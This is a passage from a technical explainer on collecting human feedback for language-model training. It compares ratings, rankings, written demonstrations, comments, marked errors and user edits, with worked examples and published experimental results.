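The labels also depend on how people use the scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same seven options to a dataset more than four times as large. Scale AI's annotators, who judged the general, science and coding prompts, most often rated one response "better" than the other. The averaged judgements of Translated's annotators, who covered the other languages, clustered around zero. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that the two firms may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from an older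 collection, ShareGPT.

Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI's annotators also produced the earlier dataset, in which judgements clustered around zero, and the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT. Whatever the cause, the scaled loss gives a "better" twice the weight of a "slightly better", so annotators who tend to express stronger preferences have more influence on the reward model.

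### Ratings against rankings

Ratings allow a simpler loss. The reward model predicts the score an annotator would give a single response, and the loss is the squared error. If the annotator gave response A a 4 and the model predicted 3.2, the loss is 0.8², or 0.64. Two responses with different ratings also imply a preference, since a response rated 5 should beat one rated 4, but whether people would make the same choice if asked directly has to be tested.

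Bansal, Dang and Grover tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. The researchers had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, judge 500 pairs of these responses. One group of 13 workers rated each of the 1,000 responses on its own, from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. Four workers judged each response or pair, and the researchers combined three of their answers.

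The ratings and the direct choices conflicted for 59.4% of the pairs. GPT-3.5 did the same tasks on 42,000 pairs, and its ratings and choices conflicted for 58% of them.

These figures count it as a conflict when one method produces a tie and the other a winner, and most of the conflicts in the human feedback were of that kind. In 27.5% of all pairs, the ratings were equal but the people who compared the responses chose a winner. In another 17.5%, the ratings differed but the people who compared the responses called a tie. The two methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner.

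Overly generous ratings were probably part of the reason. About 80% of responses got more than 4 out of 7, and people often gave the full 7, which left little room to show that one good response was better than another. People also seemed to focus on different qualities in the two tasks. In one case, people comparing a pair of responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating the responses separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

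It's unclear from the experiment how much of the conflict came from the form of feedback, because different people did the two tasks and even workers doing the same task often disagreed. Bansal and colleagues strengthened this doubt when they collected a second set of ratings, this time with both responses on the screen, and compared the preferences implied by the two sets. The conflict rate was 58%, even though both sets were ratings. They take this as a sign that people judge differently when they can compare responses, but it could equally mean that single judgements of similar responses are noisy whatever the form of feedback.

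To test the effect on evaluation, they then trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, using GPT-3.5's feedback because the set of human feedback was too small. Alpaca wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and both reward models scored them. People then compared each reward model's highest-scoring response with one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When the judges chose between responses directly, Alpaca's unselected responses won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the model trained on ratings won 39.2%, and those picked by the model trained on choices won 45.1%. When the judges rated each response separately, selection by the ratings-trained model improved on unselected responses by 5.0 points, and selection by the choice-trained model by 4.3. Training on choices therefore looked about twice as effective as training on ratings when the judges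 chose directly, but no better when they rated responses separately.

The second result is close to a tie, so it is weak evidence that ratings make better training data, but it is a good reason to distrust an evaluation that uses the same form of feedback as the training. The models and crowd workers are from 2023, so we can't assume the exact rates apply to specialists judging today's chatbots.

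### Collecting both

The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset allows a fairer comparison of ratings and preferences because the same annotators gave both. They first rated each of two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then stated a preference and wrote a justification. Here the two agreed closely. The correlation between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90, and in 93.4% of the strong preferences the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points.

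Bansal and colleagues found much more conflict. The Nvidia study's design probably explains much of the difference, since someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 1 is unlikely to prefer the second. The Nvidia team also removed outlying judgements before averaging.

Even so, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences. Wang and colleagues cite a survey-research study from 2000 in which forced rankings also separated people's preferences more finely than ratings did.

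They then trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same language model.

| Human labels used | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Graded preferences | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted into pairs | 92.9 |
| Ratings, then graded preferences | 93.7 |

Training on ratings and training on graded preferences worked about equally well, and training on both worked slightly better. Ratings converted into preferences served as a control, since they added no information beyond the original ratings, and they brought no improvement. The order of training also mattered. A model trained on preferences first and ratings second scored only 92.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in scale, because a model trained on preferences can produce rewards from about −35 to 5, which is a poor starting point for learning scores from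 0 to 4.

A gain of 0.7 points is small, and each model's RewardBench score was the best from several saved versions, which favours lucky results. In 2025, HelpSteer3-Preference described RewardBench as no longer relevant for the strongest reward models, because top scores were above 95% and the test contained giveaways. In the mathematics problems, for instance, the preferred and rejected answers marked the final result differently, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

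The effect on a finished chatbot was larger. DPO on the direct preferences raised the chatbot's score on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares its answers with another model's, from 38.1 to 40.4. DPO on preferences derived from the ratings instead lowered it from 38.1 to 32.6. This is better evidence for asking people directly which response they prefer if the aim is to train on pairs, although the scores came from an AI judge.

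For its next dataset, Nvidia concentrated on preferences. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, each with a preference strength and a reason of one or two sentences. Wang and colleagues trained their conventional reward models on these comparisons with the scaled loss, without first training them on ratings. Their main experiments don't test whether adding ratings would have helped, so the evidence for collecting both still comes mostly from the 2024 results. Collecting both is still reasonable, because annotators probably spend most of their time reading and checking the responses, and adding a preference after that takes little more than a click.

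Ratings also let a developer keep only good responses for supervised fine-tuning by setting a threshold, such as 3 out of 4, because each score has a fixed meaning. With a reward model trained on preferences, the developer can only pick the best response from each group, even if the whole group is poor.

### What an order cannot express

A ranking does not record the annotator's reasons. Someone who ranks response A above response B may have noticed the wrong temperature in B, liked A's explanation, or disliked the word "always" in B. A reward model trained on many pairs can learn which features annotators tend to prefer, but features that usually appear together, such as being correct and being well explained, remain hard to separate.

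Asking annotators for reasons does not automatically solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out the annotator's justification and then name the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. The team had fewer than 7,000 examples, in no fixed format, so the result is stronger evidence about that method than about the value of reasons.

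Rankings also don't record how much better one response is than another, although the rewards appear to show it. Suppose that 95% of annotators prefer response A to a copy of A with a spelling mistake. The Bradley-Terry model will put the gap between their rewards at about 2.9. If only 69% prefer A to response B, which contains a false claim, because the others don't know that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, that gap is 0.8. The spelling mistake then looks more than three times as bad as the false answer. The gap measures how much annotators agree about which response is better, not how much better it is. Strength labels help, as long as the annotators notice the error.

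A ranking also doesn't show whether even the best response is acceptable. Rewards of 1.2 for response A and 0.4 for response B give A a 69% chance of being preferred, and so do rewards of −8.8 and −9.6. *Direct Preference Optimization* states the general rule that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged zero, but this moves all the scores together and can't show whether a particular prompt had any good response. The best HelpSteer2-Preference reward model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to about 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

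In one example from Nvidia's guidelines, the prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. If annotators had to choose and picked 10 pm, training would make the chatbot more likely to give that answer. Nvidia therefore let them mark such pairs "Neither response is valid". Both datasets leave these judgements out, and HelpSteer3-Preference drops a pair if even one annotator chose that option. Leaving them out keeps wrong answers from being labelled as preferred in the training data, but the chatbot also doesn't learn that both answers were wrong.

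## Suggesting improvements: written answers, comments and marked passages

Annotators who suggest improvements can add information to the training data that ranking can't, such as the correct boiling point when both ranked answers get it wrong. Some annotators write the whole answer themselves. Others comment on what is wrong with the model's answer, or mark the faulty passage and leave a model to write a replacement.

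### Written answers as training targets

A demonstration uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. For a prompt x and an annotator's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

At each position, the training program gives the model the prompt and the annotator's answer so far. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's next token. Suppose the annotator wrote "Roughly 90 °C" and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.2 after "Roughly". The loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22.

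The probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of "90" lowers the total for the other tokens. Each update pushes down every alternative in proportion to its current probability, whether it is false, like "100", or as good an answer as "90", like "89". Here it pushes "100" down five times as hard as "89", but only because the model was five times as likely to write it. A demonstration therefore shows the model what to do but not what to avoid, whereas a preference pair includes a bad example, labelled as the worse of the two.

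The model is also trained only on the annotator's text, never on text it generated itself. Response B begins "At 3,000 metres water always boils at", and a demonstration that begins "Roughly 90 °C" does not show how to continue from those words. The model may generalise from the demonstration to its own opening, but nothing in the loss requires it to.

Extra demonstrations can add little. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, fine-tuned one copy of a small language model, T5-large, on 1,000 human answers to factual questions and another on all 3,853 they had. An automatic checker found no factual error in 74.9% of the first model's sentences and 75.6% of the second's. The second model's answers were somewhat more complete, but each human answer had taken about 15 minutes to write. The experiment used only one small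 model, and the checker was itself a model that made mistakes, so the closeness of the two figures matters more than their exact values.

Developers had begun to rely less on purely human writing before this. When OpenAI's trainers wrote conversations for ChatGPT in 2022, they could see suggestions written by a model, so some of the demonstrations were probably partly machine-written. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team found that responses sampled from its fine-tuned model were often competitive with those its annotators wrote by hand, and it moved annotation effort to preferences. This was sensible because a model that already writes as well as its annotators would learn little from copying them, but the annotators may still be able to tell which of its responses is better.

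### Who still writes answers

Human writing is now most valuable where models still fail. Experts recruited by Mercor write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model answer wrongly, and then correct its answer, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("How much doctors and lawyers earn from training AI") on the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

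Finding such problems is getting harder. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, said he had written problems that he was convinced no model would solve for another two years. He then entered them into the latest version of ChatGPT and had the answers within half an hour.

Experts in software engineering, biology and medicine also show models difficult questions with their answers, according to Palazzolo's column *Where Reinforcement Learning is Going* on the technology news site The Information. On other projects, people write only the question. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* ("The latest move by the mega-millionaire Milei listens to most") follows Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, Florida, who works for Mercor in the evenings. Her team of 40 contractors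 invents cases and uses them to write instructions for a model. In one task, the model is given interview notes, school records and a medical report, and writes the social and developmental history of a primary-school pupil, which a second team reviews.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes work on Mercor, Surge and similar platforms as mostly experts writing complex prompts and grading the responses, although some tasks involve correcting or generating data. The Mercor contractors in 凤凰网's article wrote ideal answers, but each answer came with a rubric, and the client may have mainly wanted the rubrics.

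Companies still pay people to write answers in 2026, mainly in specialist fields. The press accounts don't show how laboratories use these answers, because the workers who talk to journalists seldom see that stage. An expert's answer can serve as a target for supervised fine-tuning, a reference for an AI judge, or part of a private test.

### From a comment to a training target

A comment can give the reasons that a ranking leaves out. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) uses research on teaching to consider what makes a comment useful. One model of feedback it discusses separates verification, which tells the learner whether an answer is right, from elaboration, which covers everything else. In another, feedback should explain what the goal is, how to reach it and where to go next.

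By these standards, the comment that 100 °C is only right near sea level is incomplete, because it doesn't give the right temperature. Feedback can also make learners perform worse, as it did in 38% of the cases analysed in one review that Borges and colleagues cite. Their paper is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether findings about students apply to language models.

The best-documented way to train on comments is Imitation Learning from Language Feedback (ILF). Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with 5,000 comments from annotators hired through Surge AI. It extends their 2022 method and has five steps:

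1. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions writes a summary of a post.
2. An annotator comments on the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. The same model receives the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five new versions, called refinements.
4. The model scores each refinement by answering a yes-or-no question about whether it improves on the first summary. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", averaged over five wordings of the question.
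5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 on the refinement with the highest score, using only the post as the prompt.

The last step trains the model with the same supervised loss used for demonstrations, but on the refinement instead of a human-written answer. The prompt doesn't include the comment or the first summary, so the model learns to write the improved version directly.

Scheurer and colleagues derive this procedure from an ideal model that would write each summary with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the summary's quality and β determines how much quality counts. Nobody can sample from that model directly, so the researchers sample refinements and weight each one in proportion to exp(βR). If two refinements score 0.9 and 0.6, their weights are 0.57 and 0.43 when β is 1, and 0.998 and 0.002 when β is 20. The researchers let β grow without limit, which leaves only the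 best refinement. The derivation also assumes that all the refinements were equally likely, which is convenient but can't be exactly true.

### What the comments achieved

ILF depends on a model understanding the comment. To test this understanding, the researchers asked models to remove specific offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest alone. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion and 1.7% for one with 1 billion. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are a poor guide to how well a current one would do.

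A capable model can still follow a comment and produce a wrong answer. Given the comment about sea level, it might change response B to 90 °C, "below 100 °C" or 80 °C. All three versions are consistent with the comment, so if they are scored only on whether they follow it, the one with 80 °C could become the training target.

In the Reddit experiment, people preferred the selected refinements to the first summaries 69.1% of the time. Much of that improvement didn't need a comment, since people still preferred the new summary 59.4% of the time when the model had to improve its first one without a comment. When the model had the comment but the refinement was picked at random, the figure was 63.9%. The selected refinements addressed the comment's most important point in 57.4% of cases, so roughly two in five probably taught the model something other than what the annotator had asked for.

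The scoring step was also weak. Refinements chosen by the model's score beat randomly chosen ones 56% of the time, while the longest refinements did so 65% of the time. This is probably because 77% of the comments were about coverage, usually something important that the summary had left out, and a longer summary has room for more.

In the final test, people compared each trained model's summaries with ones written by annotators, and the table shows how often people preferred the model's. Scheurer and colleagues ran two separate evaluations, each covering only some of the methods.

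| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the first summaries | 22.5% | |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on those first summaries | 27.3% | |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Best of 64 summaries, picked by a reward model | | 45.1% |
| ILF, then best of 64 picked by a reward model | | 50.8% |

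Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so ILF and fine-tuning on human summaries are best treated as equal. Even a tie is surprising, because the human summaries were better than the refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that refinements are easier for a model to imitate. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had an average loss of 1.61 on the human summaries and 1.37 on the refinements, so the refinements were closer to what it would have written itself.

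Annotators took about 183 seconds to write a comment, almost as long as the 196 seconds they took to write a whole summary. Choosing between two summaries took 62 seconds. However, the summaries were at most 48 tokens long, and commenting on a long response should save much more time compared with rewriting it.

The combination in the last row was the only method to match human writing. It used comments to train the summary model and pairwise comparisons to train the reward model, so each kind of feedback seems to have added something the other did not. However, the system had to write 64 summaries for each one it delivered.

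The content of the comments probably matters too. In the 2022 study, the researchers wrote the comments themselves and often described what the ideal text should contain. ILF beat the model that wrote the first summaries when it used 100 of those comments, but did worse than that model with 100 comments from hired annotators, whose feedback was more varied. Scheurer and colleagues think the difference in comments may be a significant cause, which would fit the teaching research's emphasis on telling learners how to reach the goal.

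### A model that writes the comments

ILF uses each comment once, to produce one training target. For Nvidia's HelpSteer3 project, Wang and colleagues used the comments themselves as demonstrations, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to write such comments when given a prompt and a response. They trained it on all three comments kept for each response, so that it would learn several ways of criticising the same text, and left out responses on which even those three annotators disagreed widely.

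The resulting feedback model works while a chatbot is answering and doesn't change the chatbot's parameters. After the chatbot writes a response, the feedback model writes ten comments on it. The system discards any comment that describes the response as perfectly helpful, then randomly selects up to three of the rest. A separate edit model uses these to revise the response before the user sees it.

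This raised the score on Arena Hard from 85.0 to 87.0 with Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B as the chatbot. The margins of error are about 1.5 points either way, so the gain is uncertain. The improvement was much clearer with the weaker Llama 3.3 70B, whose score rose from 62.4 to 74.8.

To test whether the comments were responsible, the team trained a second edit model on the same edits without the comments. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 for the model trained with comments. Neither model had the final round of reinforcement learning that produced the 87.0. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model without comments scored higher, at 67.4 compared with 64.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that comments help with difficult tasks but not with simple ones. That is plausible, since a straightforward question leaves little to criticise, but the difference on Arena Hard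 is small enough to need confirming.

Training on human comments also seems to have helped. When the untrained Nemotron model commented on and edited its own responses, it scored 84.6, slightly below its starting score. Its comments were four to five times as long as the trained model's and often included requests for more detail.

The feedback model's main weakness is that many of its comments describe a response without suggesting any change. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about two in ten were usable. This may be partly because the instructions asked annotators to rate the response and explain how helpful it was, and a model trained on those comments will imitate them. To get more usable comments, the team generated up to 64 and preferred those containing words such as "however", "improve" and "lack". The Arena Hard score rose from 87.0 to 89.0 with 16 usable comments instead of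 two.

Combining 16 usable comments with eight first drafts per prompt brought the score to 91.0. Picking the best of 16 ordinary responses took about as much computation and scored 88.5. When a newer model chose the final response, the system scored 92.7. DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model at the time of the comparison in March 2025, scored 92.3.

An AI judge gave those scores, and the check with people was small. Three in-house annotators compared the full system's responses with the chatbot's on 50 prompts. On six prompts, at least one annotator rejected both responses. On the other 44, they preferred the system's response on 16, preferred the chatbot's on 7 and rated the two about the same on 21. If the system made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen about 9% of the time.

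Nvidia also used the system to produce training data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on about 22,000 of the revised responses raised its Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 88.8, with no comments given to it when it answered. The method resembles ILF, except that a model writes the comments instead of an annotator. People's comments still influence the result through this model, which also repeats their habits.

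### Marking the faulty passage

To mark a passage, the annotator highlights the words at fault and picks the type of error from a list. A program can turn this directly into a label, without having to interpret free text. Wu and colleagues built a training method, Fine-Grained RLHF, on such marks.

Their annotators saw a question, several Wikipedia passages and a model's response. They marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and claims that the passages contradicted or didn't support. The third type of error, missing information, has no location in the response, so the annotators marked the sentences in the passages that the response should have used.

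When two people marked the same response, they rarely highlighted exactly the same words. But they agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether a clause (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) contained irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text 83% of the time. The researchers therefore ignored the exact boundaries and labelled whole sentences for factual errors, whole clauses for relevance and whole responses for completeness.

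They trained a separate reward model for each type. The relevance and factuality models give +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to a segment with one, and the completeness model gives one score to the whole response. During reinforcement learning with PPO, the chatbot receives each reward at the end of the segment it belongs to:

reward at token t = Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(segment ending at t) − penalty

Here k runs over the three reward models, wₖ is the weight of reward model k, and the penalty is the usual one for moving away from the original model. The team set the weights to 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

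Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether water boils faster at high altitude. The first sentence of the response wrongly claims that it takes longer, and the second correctly explains that the boiling point is lower. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for the false claim, for a total of −0.2. The second gets 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for being correct and 0.3 because the response is complete, for a total of 1.1. In the same illustration, an ordinary reward model gives the whole response a single score of −0.35 after its last token, which doesn't show which sentence was wrong.

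To compare the two methods, the researchers had the same annotators rank responses in pairs and trained another chatbot on the rankings. Marking and ranking each took about six minutes per question. The automatic checker rated 74.9% of sentences as factual before either kind of training, 78.1% after training on rankings and 81.6% after training on marks. Training on rankings lowered the share of clauses without a relevance error from 51.3% to 48.2%, while training on marks left it unchanged. The checkers were the same reward models that had guided the training on marks, which favours that method, but people who marked errors in the new responses found the same pattern.

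People preferred the overall response of the chatbot trained on marks in 30.5% of 200 cases and that of the one trained on rankings in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. That difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence about specific errors, which are what the marks describe, is stronger.

A separate experiment suggests that locating a fault is useful in itself. The team trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity detector in place of annotators. A single reward at the end of the text reduced the toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.130, and a reward after every sentence reduced it to 0.081.

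Developers who use separate rewards must also decide how much each kind of error matters. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, responses became about a quarter shorter and the share of sentences judged factual fell from 81.6% to 76.0%. When they removed the relevance reward, the chatbot copied long stretches of the passages.

### What a mark leaves out

A mark on "100 °C" in response B shows where the mistake is but not that the answer should be about 90 °C. Training makes the marked claim less likely, but the chatbot has to produce the right temperature in a sampled response before a reward can reinforce it. The chatbot could also avoid the penalty for a false claim by leaving the temperature out.

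Text that annotators leave unmarked is labeled "no error", including any false sentences they miss. Wu and colleagues reduced this risk by giving annotators passages to check against and a human-written reference answer. Annotators judging ordinary chatbot responses would often have neither.

The completeness reward discourages the chatbot from leaving things out. When the researchers removed it, the responses were short and accurate but omitted relevant information. This reward model learned from preference pairs derived from the annotators' corrections, rather than directly from their marks. The annotators had also rewritten each response to fix its errors, and the researchers used these corrected versions to determine which sentences from the passages a complete response should draw on. They then sampled four new responses to each question and labelled one as more complete than another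 if it matched those sentences more closely, which produced 6,821 pairs.

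## Correcting responses: what an edit teaches a model

When someone edits a model's response, the developer has both the original and the edited version to train on. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. It focuses on people who use a writing or coding assistant and fix its drafts because they need the result themselves, so the developer doesn't have to pay for the edits. The training works the same way with edits from paid annotators.

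### One edit, three signals

In the running example, the original y is response B, "At 3,000 metres water always boils at 100 °C." In the edited version y′, someone has replaced "100" with "about 90". The simplest approach treats y′ as a target text, with the same loss as for a demonstration:

loss = −log π(y′|x)

The edit also implies a preference, because people presumably change a response to make it better. DPO can therefore train on the pair, with the edited response y′ as chosen and the original response y as rejected.

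Finally, the amount of editing is a cost, c. Misra and colleagues measure it by the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. In their experiments, they divide this by the number of tokens in the original. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, response B has ten. The edit replaces one token and inserts another, so c is 2/10, or 0.2. If nobody changes a response, c is 0.

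To train on costs, developers first fit a model f that predicts how much editing a response will need:

loss for f = (f(x, y) − c)²

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to lower the average of the following quantity over its own responses:

f(x, y) + β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Misra and colleagues use a more cautious version for their proofs that assumes the highest cost compatible with the data. They acknowledge that computing it is impractical in general.

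The target text trains the chatbot to write the edited sentence, including the word "always", which the editor left in. The preference pair shows only that the sentence is better with "about 90" than with "100". The size of the edit shows that response B needed a small change, but not which words were wrong.

One weakness of edit cost as a signal is that a small change can fix a serious mistake. If the editor had replaced response B with the whole of response A, the edit cost would have been 1.2, six times as high, although the factual error was the same. Correcting a wrong digit in a drug dose would have a lower edit cost than rewriting a clumsy paragraph.

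### What the method assumes about editors

Misra and colleagues prove results about all three methods. Two of the proofs depend on an assumption about how people edit, which they call the balance equation:

q(y′|x, y) / q(y|x, y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x)

Here q(y′|x, y) is the probability that a person given response y changes it to y′, and π* is the best chatbot that training could produce. Suppose π* is nine times as likely to write the sentence with "about 90" as with "100". Then a person given the "100" version must be nine times as likely to change it to "about 90" as a person given the "about 90" version is to change it to "100".

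If people edit like this, the preferences implied by their edits follow the Bradley-Terry formula. This matters because only one text in each pair comes from the chatbot, whereas the usual theory of DPO assumes that both do.

In this theory, the best chatbot is the one whose responses people edit the least, after allowing for the penalty. It may not be the most accurate, because people who share a misconception would change a true answer to match it.

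The theory also assumes that a person has at least some chance, γ, of turning any draft into the ideal response in a single edit, so edited texts are closer to the ideal, as a group, than the drafts were. If γ is 0.8, at most a fifth of the original distance remains after editing, but if γ is 0.1, up to nine tenths may remain.

A chatbot trained to reproduce edited responses learns whatever faults the editors left in, and collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't help. This method therefore suits cases where editors fix nearly everything or the drafts are already close to ideal. Preference training doesn't have this limit, because the edited response only has to be better than the original. But it needs pairs of original and edited responses that cover the kinds of response the chatbot might produce after training.

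Learning from costs should need the fewest examples when a simple rule can predict the cost and the original chatbot produces good responses fairly often. All three results give how much data is enough to guarantee a certain quality, but they don't show which method will do best on a particular dataset.

### Tests with simulated users

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write summaries and emails based on articles. A second model, Qwen 3 32B, acted as the user and edited the drafts to match preferences that the first model wasn't shown. Each kind of article had its own list of preferences, such as bullet points, brevity or "second person narrative".

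A "strong" user applied the whole list in every edit, and a "weak" user applied only a random part of it. For each type of user, the team collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. They then trained the writing model in several ways and measured the average editing cost (lower is better) over 200 new requests, with the strong user making all the edits.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
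|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited texts as targets | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on original and edited texts | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The first row gives a rough idea of the noise, because the untrained model is the same in both email columns but its cost differs by 0.02.

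As the theory predicts, training on edited texts as targets cut the cost of summaries from 0.95 to 0.54 when the edits were thorough, but barely reduced it when they were partial. With the weak user's edits, DPO did better than training on targets on both tasks, though the evidence is convincing only for emails. For summaries, the target-trained model's cost varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. In a second test, with Llama 3.3 70B playing the user, the two methods were almost level, at 0.77 for targets and 0.78 for DPO.

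On summaries edited by the strong user, DPO did worse than no training. The models trained with DPO or with both losses tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The team cut off every method's responses once they had repeated 200 characters, but repetition before that point may still have raised the cost.

Training on the sum of the two losses gave by far the best summaries, so the target text and the preference pair seem to supply different information. But on emails with partial edits, the combination was no better than no training. Misra and colleagues suggest they may have chosen the wrong balance between the two losses, since they tuned it on held-out edits rather than on the final editing cost.

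The last row shows the results of an algorithm that removes the need to choose one method in advance. It tries the three trained models (targets, DPO and both losses) on incoming requests and gradually favours the one whose responses need the least editing. It was close to the best method in every column, though never the best itself.

Misra and colleagues did not test the cost-based method because it was too hard to implement, so the case for it is only theoretical. Their users were simulated by a language model, which compares every draft with its list of preferences, while a real person might get bored and stop checking. They leave a study with people to future work. The preferences were mostly about style and format, so the experiment shows that edits can teach a model someone's taste, but it doesn't test whether they can teach it facts such as the boiling point of water on a mountain.

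### Edited responses in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models first ranked responses and could then improve the chosen one by editing it. Each edit produced a ranking of three responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

Suppose an annotator prefers response A to response B, then edits A to add that pasta will need longer to cook. The edited response is better than either of the model's responses, and ranking it above A and A above B gives three preference pairs. The annotator also has less to fix when editing the preferred response than when editing the worse one.

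For programming, Meta automated much of the correction. Llama 3 wrote solutions to programming problems, and software checked and ran them. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. Meta collected about a million conversations this way, and about 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct once the model revised them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this method costs less and isn't limited by annotators' expertise. It needs a program that can detect the mistake, so it can't replace a person who improves an explanation or an email.

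### Near-identical pairs and DPO

Meta also discarded pairs whose responses were similar. Corrections often produce such pairs. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which reviews earlier work on DPO, describes an observed loss of accuracy when the two responses in a pair are only a few edits apart.

The DPO loss depends on how the probabilities of the two texts change relative to each other, so it can fall even if the edited text becomes less likely. For example, suppose the chatbot gives the original sentence about boiling water a probability of 0.04 and the edited sentence 0.01. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter here.) An update lowers the original to 0.004 and the edited version to 0.005. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, although the chatbot is now only half as likely to write the correct sentence. The lost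 probability has gone to other texts, and the pair doesn't show whether those are any good.

This is more likely to happen when the two texts are nearly the same. Both versions begin "At 3,000 metres water always boils at", and the chatbot gives these tokens the same probability in each. They therefore cancel out when the loss compares the two texts, and nothing in the loss keeps their probability from falling. The remaining tokens appear in very similar contexts, so an update that makes "100 °C" less likely can easily affect "about 90 °C" too. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* also cites an analysis showing that DPO tends to lower the probability of the rejected response faster than it raises that of the preferred one.

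One remedy is to add the target loss to the DPO loss, as Misra and colleagues did in their combined method:

loss = DPO loss − λ log π(y′|x)

The constant λ sets the weight of the second term, which rises whenever the edited text becomes less likely. In the example, halving the edited text's probability adds 0.69λ to the loss, while the DPO part falls by 0.08. If λ is above about 0.11, the update raises the total loss, so training would not push the model toward it.

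Researchers have also designed losses for this purpose. Smaug adds a term to the DPO loss, meant to keep log-probabilities high when the two texts are only a few edits apart. ORPO replaces the DPO loss with the target loss plus a penalty based on the odds of the two responses.

The summary results are consistent with this explanation, since adding the target loss to DPO cut the cost from 1.08 to 0.21 with the strong user's edits. But they don't confirm it, because Misra and colleagues don't report how the probabilities of the two texts changed, and the combined method still produced some repetition.

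### Training a model to make the edits

Developers can train a separate model to make edits instead of training the chatbot to write the edited text directly. The HelpSteer3 edit model described in the previous section is an example.

Wang and colleagues had not recorded which comments each annotator had acted on, so they used a language model to compare every comment with the annotator's summary of the changes. They dropped comments that the summary didn't address, because otherwise the model they were training would have learned to ignore some of its instructions. They also presented the remaining comments in every possible order, so that the model would not give more weight to whichever came first.

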